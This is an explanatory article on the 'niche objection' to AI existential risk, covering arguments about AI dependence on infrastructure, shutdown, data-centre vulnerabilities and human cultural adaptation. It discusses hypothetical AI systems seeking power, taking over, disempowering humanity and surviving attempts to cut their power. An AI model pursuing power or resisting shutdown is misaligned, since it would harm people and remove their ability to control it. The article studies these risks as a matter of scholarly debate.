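# The niche objection to AI risk: whether intelligence that depends on human-built infrastructure can still be dangerous

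## What is the niche objection to AI risk?

The niche objection is an argument against the view that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. Computers work only where people have provided what they need to run. A server in a desert with no power supply does nothing, and any server does little once its cooling fails or its broken parts aren't replaced. People who raise the objection ask why anyone should fear a machine that depends on humans to keep it running.

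The word "niche" comes from ecology, where it means the conditions in which a species can live. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on the value of general intelligence, contrasts most species, which keep to particular habitats, with humans, who spread from the African savannah into deserts, tundra, tropical forests and oceanic islands. For a machine, the niche is the set of surroundings in which it can function and pursue its goals. Nearly all of the niche of present AI systems consists of engineered environments, meaning surroundings that people have arranged so that a machine can work in them. Examples include a data centre, a software interface through which a program sends commands, and a road that a company has mapped in advance for its driverless cars. Much of the objection's appeal comes from the contrast between humans, who seem able to live anywhere, and machines that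 work only where people have prepared the surroundings for them.

### The case that the objection targets

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, sets out the standard case for AI risk step by step. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over humans would affect those plans. The argument is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Some deployed systems will then seek power in ways that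 together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and that will be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In April 2021 Carlsmith roughly estimated the probability that all these steps hold at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to above 10 per cent.

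An AI system may seek power because power helps with almost any objective. If a system's objectives conflict with what people want, its efforts to gain and keep power will set it against them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination may be hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) summarises the case in three claims before criticising it: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad by human standards, and such systems would be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by slowly gathering resources. The niche objection mainly challenges the last claim. Someone who accepts the objection can grant that AI systems will have goals, even bad ones, and still doubt that they could do much to achieve them.

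### The missing step

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the objection looks like this:

1. An AI system functions only inside a niche that people build, power and repair.
2. Outside that niche, or once people stop maintaining it, the system can do nothing.
3. A system that can do nothing without people's upkeep is no serious danger to people.

Conclusion: AI is no serious danger to people.

The first two premises are broadly true of today's systems, though they may not stay true. The trouble lies in the third. A car needs fuel, roads and mechanics, all of which people provide, and cars kill people every day. A defender of the objection can fairly answer that nobody expects cars to overthrow a government, and that the warnings about AI concern harm on a far greater scale. But then the third premise needs a reason of its own, some account of why dependence should rule out harm on that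 scale. Four different reasons are available, and each gives a different argument:

- The intelligence version: real intelligence copes with many kinds of surroundings and an AI copes only with those that people have prepared, so the AI is not truly or generally intelligent and lacks what the warnings credit it with.
- The ceiling version: an AI does everything it does with the knowledge, tools and industry of the civilisation around it, so it cannot far outrun that civilisation.
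- The survival version: an AI that needs people to keep it running would bring about its own end by destroying them, so it could not, or would not, destroy them.
- The shutdown version: people supply everything that an AI needs, so they can always stop it by withdrawing the supply.

The intelligence version of the objection depends on how intelligence is defined. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a group of definitions that equate intelligence with adaptation to an environment. On these definitions, a subject's level of intelligence varies with where it is, much as a history teacher may do well on a question about history and badly on one about physics. Because people usually also want an overall measure, one proposal is to add up a subject's results across all environments. According to the paper, nobody can test every environment, so any selection will introduce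 some bias. For example, the failure of the server in the desert counts for a great deal or almost nothing depending on how much weight deserts get. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think it unfair to hold such a failure against the machine. But Carlsmith notes that very little in his case for AI risk depends on the word "intelligence", and he invites readers who dislike it to substitute a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. Anyone using the intelligence version to weaken his argument therefore has to show that AI systems will lack those abilities in the places where they operate.

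Grace supplies much of the argument for the ceiling version, although she does not frame it in terms of infrastructure. She argues that humans are powerful largely because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations, and that any one mind adds very little to the total. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. She infers that we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to make better weapons than a whole society can. Her conclusion is narrower than the ceiling version, because she allows that a set of AI systems could together be more capable than a large number of people. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than humans both at drawing on shared knowledge and at coordinating with one another.

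*The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, presents the survival version in its everyday form. It argues that AIs which exterminated humanity would be committing "mass suicide", because the electricity would stop soon afterwards. The argument uses a premise from researchers who worry about AI. They often appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will adopt some of the same intermediate ones, including staying in existence. The post replies that an AI with this goal has every reason to keep alive the people who run the power stations. This is a claim about what an AI would choose. Whether an AI could kill everyone if it chose to is a separate question, and the phrase "could not, or would not" covers both. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a milder form that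 does not require strict dependence. Humans look after bees because bees do useful work that would be hard to replace, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks) might look after humans for a similar reason, or because they might prove useful later.

The shutdown version works only if somebody notices the danger, has access to the switch, and is willing to accept the consequences of using it, all before the damage is done. *The AI apocalypse myth* moves to this version in response to pressure from readers, and adds that simple systems often turn off complicated ones, as a virus can turn off a human. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Richards and colleagues, makes a related but more cautious claim. It argues that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, would have to overcome many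 physical limits before it could go rogue, and that researchers would have several natural checkpoints along the way to reduce the risk.

These four arguments are independent, so refuting one does not refute the others. Even if philosophers agreed that a system confined to data centres can be fully intelligent, its operators might still be able to cut the power. If they could not, because hospitals and banks had come to rely on the system, it might still need engineers and so have a reason to keep them alive. An AI that could run its own power stations would escape both the survival and the shutdown versions, but a determined defender of the intelligence version could still call it helpless anywhere else. In conversation people switch between versions without noticing, as the discussion under *The AI apocalypse myth* shows, and this makes the objection seem harder to answer than any single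 argument within it.

The usual reply is that humans are dependent too. Carlsmith himself remarks that one person with no help or schooling would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many places, yet humans dominate the planet. If that is right, dependence on surroundings that others built cannot by itself make a being harmless. But the comparison is a weaker reply to the survival and shutdown versions of the objection, which concern dependence on the people at risk.

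### Three degrees of harm

How much each version would prove, if sound, depends on the harm in question. Serious harm means death or destruction on the scale of a major disaster or worse, after which people remain in charge. Carlsmith's figure of $1 trillion, in 2021 dollars, marks the upper part of this range. Takeover means AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes, whether or not people survive. Extinction means no humans are left.

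At its strongest, the survival version rules out only extinction. An AI that needs technicians has a reason to keep them alive, but it could still control where they live and what they work on. One reader who responded to *The AI apocalypse myth* made this point, objecting that the piece wrongly assumed that no future with living humans could count as an existential catastrophe. The ceiling version, if sound, counts against takeover and extinction, since both seem to require an AI that can overpower a whole society, but a system well below that level could still cause serious harm. The shutdown version works best against harms that build up slowly and visibly, and does little against those that are over before anyone can shut the system down. Only the intelligence version is meant to rule out extinction, takeover and lesser serious harms together, by denying that AI has the relevant abilities.

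Some of the confusion arises because writers use "existential risk" in different ways. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recommend using the term primarily for the risk of extinction, because the public debate is mostly about that. Carlsmith uses it more broadly for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can include the permanent disempowerment of people who go on living. If sound, the survival version of the objection would come close to settling the matter in the narrower sense, but would leave much of the risk in Carlsmith's sense.

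### The objection's place among sceptical arguments

"Niche objection" is a label for a family of arguments that several authors make separately, not an established term in the literature. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three arguments that are common in the press, none of which goes by that name. The Distraction Argument is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument resembles the shutdown version of the niche objection, since both rely on people having opportunities to step in. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort sceptical arguments by what they regard as the error in each, so their survey is hardly neutral, but the categories are useful for comparison. They include the beliefs that dangerous AI is too far off to worry about, that too much about it is uncertain, and that other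 problems should come first. The niche objection differs from all of these because someone could raise it even if superintelligent AI were about to arrive.

The niche objection also differs from the most common hopeful story about advanced AI, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the alignment survival story. In that story, AI systems become extremely powerful and humanity survives because engineers have given them human values. According to the niche objection, humanity would be safe even if engineers failed to do this.

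Some evidence suggests that academic writing on AI risk has neglected the facts from which the objection starts. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, selected from two large citation databases in September 2024. They found that almost none discusses material, institutional or economic conditions. The papers hardly mention access to chips, training data or server farms, and most treat AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply keep growing. Among the few exceptions is work by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that efforts to improve AI will eventually run into resource limits and the laws of physics. Bareis and colleagues take the omission as a reason to find the catastrophic scenarios implausible. That goes further than their evidence allows, since a paper can leave out the power supply and still be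 right about the danger, and their search excluded the books and blog posts where, as they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place.

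## What do today's AI systems depend on?

The niche objection starts from AI's dependence on machinery. Companies train large AI models in data centres and mostly run them there too, so a chatbot on a phone usually runs on computers somewhere else. According to *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), servers, the computers that do the processing, use about 60 per cent of a data centre's electricity on average. Cooling uses about 7 per cent in efficient large sites and over 30 per cent in less efficient company-run ones, and most of the rest goes to storage and network equipment. Batteries and generators provide backup power if the outside supply fails.

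### Electricity

The IEA estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of world consumption. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, they used 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17 per cent, while consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50 per cent. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that data centres will use 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, with AI sites accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

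These totals include a lot of computing that isn't for AI. In September 2026, the IEA tracked 93 purpose-built AI sites with a combined capacity of about 17 gigawatts. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* gives a capacity of roughly 120 gigawatts for all data centres.

Some AI data centres now draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates the capacity of the biggest sites in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic, ranks first at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, ranks second at about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time,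 so the order of the top two is uncertain.

The power supply also has to cope with large, sudden swings in demand. During training, hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation) start and stop at the same time. The load can change by more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA. Usage sometimes spikes as much as 50 per cent above what the site was designed for, according to Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026). Operators install batteries to smooth out these swings.

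Some American data centre developers are building gas power plants on site because they are tired of waiting for grid connections. The IEA calculates that powering a site reliably this way requires 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the site's demand. Investors know little about how reliable off-grid sites will be, Axios reported in *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Even a site that works perfectly without the grid needs a gas supply, spare turbine parts and people to fit them.

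If everyone walked away, the batteries would cover the first moments of a power cut, and the generators would then run until they broke down or ran out of fuel. It is harder to say how long the grid would last. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) claims that computers around the world would go dark within a few weeks if humanity ended today, but offers no calculation. Better evidence comes from *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), a study of how survivors of a catastrophe might feed themselves. Its brief review suggests that most power plants need key equipment replaced regularly, and finds little precedent for running one without modern supply chains. Even the US military has sometimes needed more than a week to start the backup generators at bases cut off from the grid. None of this gives a date for the grid's failure,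 but it makes years of unattended operation very unlikely.

### Cooling

Cooling can fail much sooner than the power supply. One current rack of AI servers, a cabinet holding 72 GPUs, draws more than 120 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. Air cooling stops being practical above roughly 35 kilowatts per rack, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), so operators pump liquid past the chips instead.

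When the power fails, a data centre's cooling plant stops at once, but its servers keep running on batteries and heating the room. The engineering consultancy Cundall warns in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* that servers may slow down or switch off "within moments". The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, adds that liquid cooling can shorten the time equipment keeps running on battery power.

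On 15 July 2026, for example, an electrical fault on the grid disturbed the voltage at a Google data centre in the Netherlands. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the controller for the chillers, which produce cold water, went offline and did not signal the pumps to restart. Construction work had put the backup out of service. The hall reached 44°C, some machines shut down, and engineers switched off the others they could reach. The interruption lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes, according to w.media's *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud's Netherlands zone* (2026).

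*AWS outage halts Coinbase trades*, published by The Stack, describes an earlier failure at an Amazon data centre in Tokyo, where a software bug disabled the cooling controls. The cooling should then have gone to full power, but in one building it shut down, an emergency mode for blowing out hot air also failed, and engineers had to check the equipment by hand. Both sites had automatic safeguards and staff. Without the staff, the safeguards could still have protected the machines by switching them off, but nobody would have been there to repair the cooling and restart the machines.

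### Chips, networks and buildings

GPUs last about five to seven years, according to a post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, the existing chips would keep working, and their number would shrink as individual chips failed. Replacing them takes a worldwide supply chain with only a few key firms at each step, and much of the skill involved is knowledge that workers have never written down. Even with that supply chain running, the IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last at least until the end of 2027.

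Networks connect the chips in a data centre and link it to its users. A model on a single machine can run without an outside connection, but it cannot then receive requests or affect anything elsewhere. Switches and routers need power and cooling, as servers do, and Google's staff had to turn off network switches in the Dutch hall as well. Data travels between sites through cables, which crews repair when storms, digging or ships' anchors break them. There is no good estimate of how long the internet would last unattended, but it could hardly run for long without electricity.

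The buildings would stand for decades, but equipment inside them can catch fire. The Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) records a gradual increase in major data-centre fires, and the lithium-ion batteries in backup power systems clearly contribute. Part of the increase may be due to the number of new buildings.

An unattended data centre runs only until an essential part fails in a way that automatic systems cannot repair. A chip that could run for another five years is useless once its cooling water stops. At present, people do nearly all the repairs that automatic systems cannot, and other people make the spare parts. The niche objection is therefore right about the physical dependence of today's systems.

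### Environments arranged for the machine

AI systems also depend on engineered environments made of software. A language model receives text, and often images, and produces more text. By itself it cannot open a file, press a button or keep a record of what it did yesterday. A program around the model, which engineers call a harness, handles all of this. It passes information to the model, carries out commands in the model's output, and controls how much of the earlier exchange the model receives at the next step.

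The harness may connect the model to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Permissions set limits, such as which files the model can change, which accounts it can use, and when a person has to approve an action. A model can easily use an airline's booking system that accepts typed commands, but it can't use a paper form at an airport counter unless somebody scans it.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that designs AI tests, showed how much the harness matters when it published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Humans can solve every game. ARC Prize also counts the actions a player needs, and its human baseline is the median number among the people who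 completed each level.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores, one for each harness. Under the Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long exchanges, a process called compaction, so the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize ran the test at six levels of OpenAI's setting for how much the model reasons before answering.

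| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's two best-known scores, 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, come from different effort settings, but the gap between the two harnesses is large at every setting. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter also made the work cheaper, with the 99.9 per cent run costing about $19,000 and the 62.7 per cent run about $26,000.

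As ARC Prize describes them, the two harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. Neither supplies the rules of a game, so Astra still had to work those out itself. The adapter let Astra keep its understanding from one move to the next instead of reconstructing it from its own notes. People can already remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the adapter can be seen as removing a handicap. ARC Prize defends the stricter Standard harness on the ground that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under it too.

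The quality of the model matters just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8 per cent under the Standard harness, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when engineers gave it retained reasoning and compaction. Three times 7.8 per cent is only 23.4 per cent. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI ran its own harness and may have used different games, but it suggests that the same kind of support does not bring a weaker model close to Astra's 99.9 per cent, which depended on both the model and the harness.

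Which score matters more for the niche objection depends on the question. The 62.7 per cent score shows what Astra can do in a plain, uniform setup. The higher score is a better guide to what it could do in the world, because companies normally deploy their models with the best harness they have.

AI systems can write some of the software tools they depend on. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a human-built harness that gave it an isolated workspace where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, then another to check its predictions against what happened. A system that can write its own tools needs less preparation from its engineers than one that must be given every tool.

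The games are still very orderly environments. Each has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize says the games do not capture the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

### Enveloping and driverless taxis

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the practice of fitting the world to the machine "enveloping". The term comes from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space within which it can work. His favourite example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a closed box with racks, jets and hot water, in which a very simple machine cleans the plates. They did not need to build a robot that could scrub plates at a sink as a person does.

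In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), Floridi extends the idea beyond the kitchen. For decades, people have been filling the world with sensors, tags, digital records and connected devices, which allow limited machines to do more and more. On his account, driverless vehicles get around more easily mainly because their surroundings now suit them better, not because they are more intelligent.

Driverless taxis are a good test of this claim. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020 in part of the Phoenix area, Arizona. Much about it fits Floridi's description. The company makes detailed three-dimensional maps of the streets before its cars carry passengers there, and it keeps the cars within a set boundary. When a car cannot resolve a situation, it can request help from a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and advises it, but the car still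 does the driving.

Driverless taxis have since spread to more cities and types of road. By the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta as well as Phoenix, and had begun to use motorways. In 2026 it added Miami and started opening in other cities in Texas and Florida. Baidu runs similar taxis in Wuhan and other Chinese cities.

Enveloping explains only part of this growth. Waymo prepared maps and hired remote staff, but San Francisco did not rebuild its streets for the cars. They share the road with cyclists, delivery vans and pedestrians who step out without looking, and no map made in advance shows where any of these will be. Floridi's account fits the dishwasher better than the taxi, because a dishwasher does not have to handle such unpredictable surroundings.

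Self-driving cars can need human help when the infrastructure around them fails. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars could treat a junction with failed lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm this, and a surge in requests caused delays. The cars had power and could detect the road, but there wasn't enough human help to respond promptly. Most human drivers got through the outage with some patience.

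Both sides of the argument can use this case. It shows that a machine can look independent for months and still rely on people in ways that appear only in an emergency. But the envelope has grown from one part of the Phoenix area to several large cities in about five years, and Floridi's idea sets no limit on that growth. If the envelope came to cover most of the places where people live and work, it would do little to keep them out of a machine's reach.

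### Three relations that "dependence" covers

People who say that AI depends on its niche may mean that it needs something to exist, that it needs something to perform well, or that it needs someone else to maintain it. These three kinds of dependence often occur together, and people can easily argue about one and then draw a conclusion about another.

Electricity is the clearest example of something AI systems need in order to exist, if "exist" means "run" for software. No AI system can run without it, but a trained model is a very large file that survives a power cut on a disk or in a copy elsewhere. Customers of Google's Dutch data centre got their services back after fifteen hours, which is longer than an animal could survive without oxygen.

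Astra needs the Provider Adapter in order to perform well, but it also runs under the Standard harness, where it still scores 62.7 per cent. A taxi needs its map in the same general way, although the company will not let the car carry passengers without it. This kind of need comes in degrees, and it can shrink as a system improves or its surroundings change.

A system that needs a resource such as power doesn't necessarily need someone else to maintain it. A solar-powered calculator needs light to run, but it can lie in a drawer for years and then work without anyone's help. A data centre needs technicians within days, if not hours. Strictly, though, its equipment only needs someone or something to repair it, and in the present economy people do that work.

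The intelligence version of the niche objection relies mainly on AI systems needing prepared surroundings to perform well. The survival and shutdown versions require both that the systems cannot run without things such as electricity and that people supply all of those things.

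## Does human intelligence depend on its surroundings in the same way?

The usual reply to the niche objection is that people also depend on surroundings that others prepared. Anthropologists have studied how far this is true, mainly to explain how a tropical ape came to live almost everywhere on land. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), people left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. By 5,000 years ago they lived in nearly every land habitat except Antarctica and some Pacific islands. Local genetic changes explain only a small part of this spread, so people must have adapted mainly through what they made and knew.

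### The cultural niche hypothesis

According to Boyd and colleagues' cultural niche hypothesis, humans live in so many habitats because they inherit tools and know-how that no individual could invent alone. Each generation learns from the one before, makes small improvements and passes on the result. A common alternative explanation is that humans are cleverer than other animals and can work out how to live wherever they find themselves. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average person is probably cleverer than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning and at reasoning about causes, but they don't think this is enough to explain why humans live in so many places.

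Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, who lived through winter months that averaged between −25°C and −35°C. They made tailored clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They built snow houses that could reach 10 to 20°C inside, and lit them with soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for their bows, so they lashed a web of sinew along the back of each one to stop it from breaking. A newcomer would need all of this and much more to survive the first winter. Very little of it is infrastructure in the way that a power grid is, since a snow house melts in spring and only the knowledge of how to build another lasts.

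### Stranded explorers

Boyd and colleagues look for evidence in what they call "the lost European explorer experiment", in which explorers get stuck in a place where local people live well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships to look for the North West Passage, a sea route around the top of North America, with a hand-picked crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik, an Inuit people whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had lived in the area for almost a thousand years.

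Starting in 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He went looking for the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive a dog sled. With these skills the expedition survived both winters and went on to become the first to sail the whole passage.

The other well-known case is that of Robert Burke and William Wills, who set out from Melbourne in 1860 to cross Australia. According to BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, they and their companion John King ran out of food on the way back and became stranded at Cooper's Creek, where the local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Henrich (2016), in his lecture *The Secret of Our Success*, explains that nardoo is hard to digest and contains an enzyme that depletes vitamin B1. Aboriginal cooks made it safe by grinding it,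 rinsing it in water and heating it. On Henrich's account, the explorers had watched local people do this but did not master the procedure. Burke and Wills died, and King lived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Henrich says that any local adolescent could have found water, made a fishing hook and set a trap.

These stories are not controlled experiments. People remember expeditions that ended in disaster, and nobody has counted the stranded parties that coped. The explorers also had other problems. The BBC blames the Australian deaths partly on poor leadership and bad planning. Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed in a region that Boyd and colleagues themselves describe as unproductive even by Arctic standards, where Inuit groups were small. Even perfect knowledge of seal hunting might not have saved all of them. The comparison with Amundsen is stronger evidence because he was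 on the same island and had the same kind of brain, but he also had teachers.

### Communities that lost their skills

If survival depends on inherited knowledge, a community should suffer when the people who hold that knowledge die. This happened to the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the group's older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. Visitors in 1853 and 1861 found that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few fish, though fish were plentiful in the local streams.

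Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. During their forty years without these tools, they had remembered that kayaks and bows existed but could not work out how to make them. They lacked tacit knowledge, skill that people have but have not written down.

Tasmania may be a larger example. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia, and the roughly 4,000 people who lived there when Europeans arrived had a toolkit of only about 24 items. People across the water in Victoria had nearly all of those tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and fishing spears. Henrich argues that a small, isolated population gradually forgets because the young have fewer skilled people to learn from. But he also says the Tasmanians "lost or never evolved"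 the missing tools, and any they never had are not evidence of forgetting. A study of ten Pacific island societies, also cited by Henrich, found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. Ten societies is a small sample, although the result held when the researchers allowed for differences in ecology.

Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna tested the idea in the laboratory, with about 100 people in each of two experiments. In the first, untrained participants tried to reproduce a picture with a complicated image-editing program, then wrote up to two pages of advice for the next "generation". Some newcomers saw the work and advice of one predecessor, and others saw those of five. By the tenth generation, everyone in the five-teacher groups was more skilled than everyone in the one-teacher groups. The second experiment started with experts, and skill declined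 over the generations, but it fell more slowly and settled at a higher level when newcomers had five teachers. Editing a picture is very different from surviving in the Arctic, and participants still had to judge for themselves whose advice to follow. But the experiments show that a group's skill can depend on how many people its members can learn from, even when those members are no cleverer than those of other groups.

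### Comparing children with apes

If humans are special mainly because they learn from one another, young children should be much better than apes at learning from others and not much better at anything else. If humans have more general intelligence, children should be better at everything. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

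Some tasks tested understanding of the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, choosing the larger of two amounts, or picking a tool that would work. Others tested social skills, such as copying a solution someone had just demonstrated, understanding a gesture, or working out what a person was trying to do. The scores are the share of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
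|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading intentions and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, which appear early and help children learn everything else.

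The tie on causality comes partly from a single trial in which participants had to use a stick to reach a reward. In that trial, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23 per cent of the children did. On the other three causality tasks, which required judging what the hidden cause was or which tool would work, the children averaged about 80 per cent and the chimpanzees about 63 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human ability might therefore be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's intentions. This would support the view that humans reason better than apes, as well as learning better.

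The study has other limits. The score for learning by watching, where the gap is widest, rests on just three trials. Human experimenters designed and ran the tests, although Herrmann and colleagues report that earlier studies found little difference when apes interacted with their own species. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compares nearly grown apes with toddlers. It is good evidence about the abilities children start with, but it doesn't show how much of an adult's ability comes from culture and how much from continued brain development.

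### The rival view

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he describes human intelligence as an adaptation to a way of life based on knowledge and cooperation. Plants and animals protect themselves with poisons, shells, speed and stealth, and these defences change only as fast as evolution allows. But humans can think of a trap or a way to remove a poison within one lifetime. *Did humans evolve to fill a "cognitive niche"?* (2010), a summary on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, describes this as a great advantage in an arms race. In a passage that Boyd and colleagues quote, Pinker says that people devise such methods "on the fly", using mental models of how the world works, and improve them through experience.

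Pinker thinks people do this with help from others. In *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche* (2013), he argues that language evolved partly because it lets people share what they have learned about causes and effects. Researchers on his side of the debate also accept that knowledge accumulates. On their account, one person works hard to discover something and everyone else can copy it with little effort.

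Boyd and colleagues think this account contains a mistake, which they explain with a model from evolutionary theory. In its simplest form, knowing how to behave in a certain place has a benefit *b*. Working it out for oneself reduces that benefit by *c*, leaving *b* − *c*. An imitator avoids this loss but benefits only if the copied behaviour suits the place, which has probability *q*, so imitators get *bq* on average. When imitators are rare, they copy people who have worked things out, so *q* is close to 1 and imitators do better than people who work things out for themselves. As imitators become more common, they increasingly copy one another, so more of what they copy is out of date or comes from somewhere else, and *q* falls. Imitation stops spreading when *bq* = *b* − *c*, at which point everybody does exactly as well as they would if nobody imitated.

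The ease of copying therefore cannot by itself explain why humans adapted so well. Imitation has to help the group produce better knowledge, and Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways it could. People can rely on their own judgement when a problem is easy and copy others when it is hard. They can slightly improve a fairly good bow instead of designing one from scratch. And they can copy whoever is most successful without knowing which part of that person's method matters. A supporter of Pinker could accept all three and still say that reasoning explains much of this success, since somebody has to judge which problems are easy and which changes are improvements.

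### How to tell the two views apart

The two views differ most clearly on whether people understand their tools. If people invent tools by reasoning about causes, at least some of them should know why a tool works and pass on the explanation with it. If tools improve mainly through generations of copying and small changes, people will often use tools that nobody in the community can explain.

Boyd and colleagues give examples of people following useful practices without understanding why they work. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant women from eating fish that often contain toxins. The women share the taboos but give quite different reasons for them. In the Americas, cooks added chilli peppers to meat, which probably protected people from food poisoning, although nobody knew about microbes. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy every step an adult demonstrates, including plainly unnecessary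 ones, while chimpanzees mostly skip those and reach the reward more efficiently.

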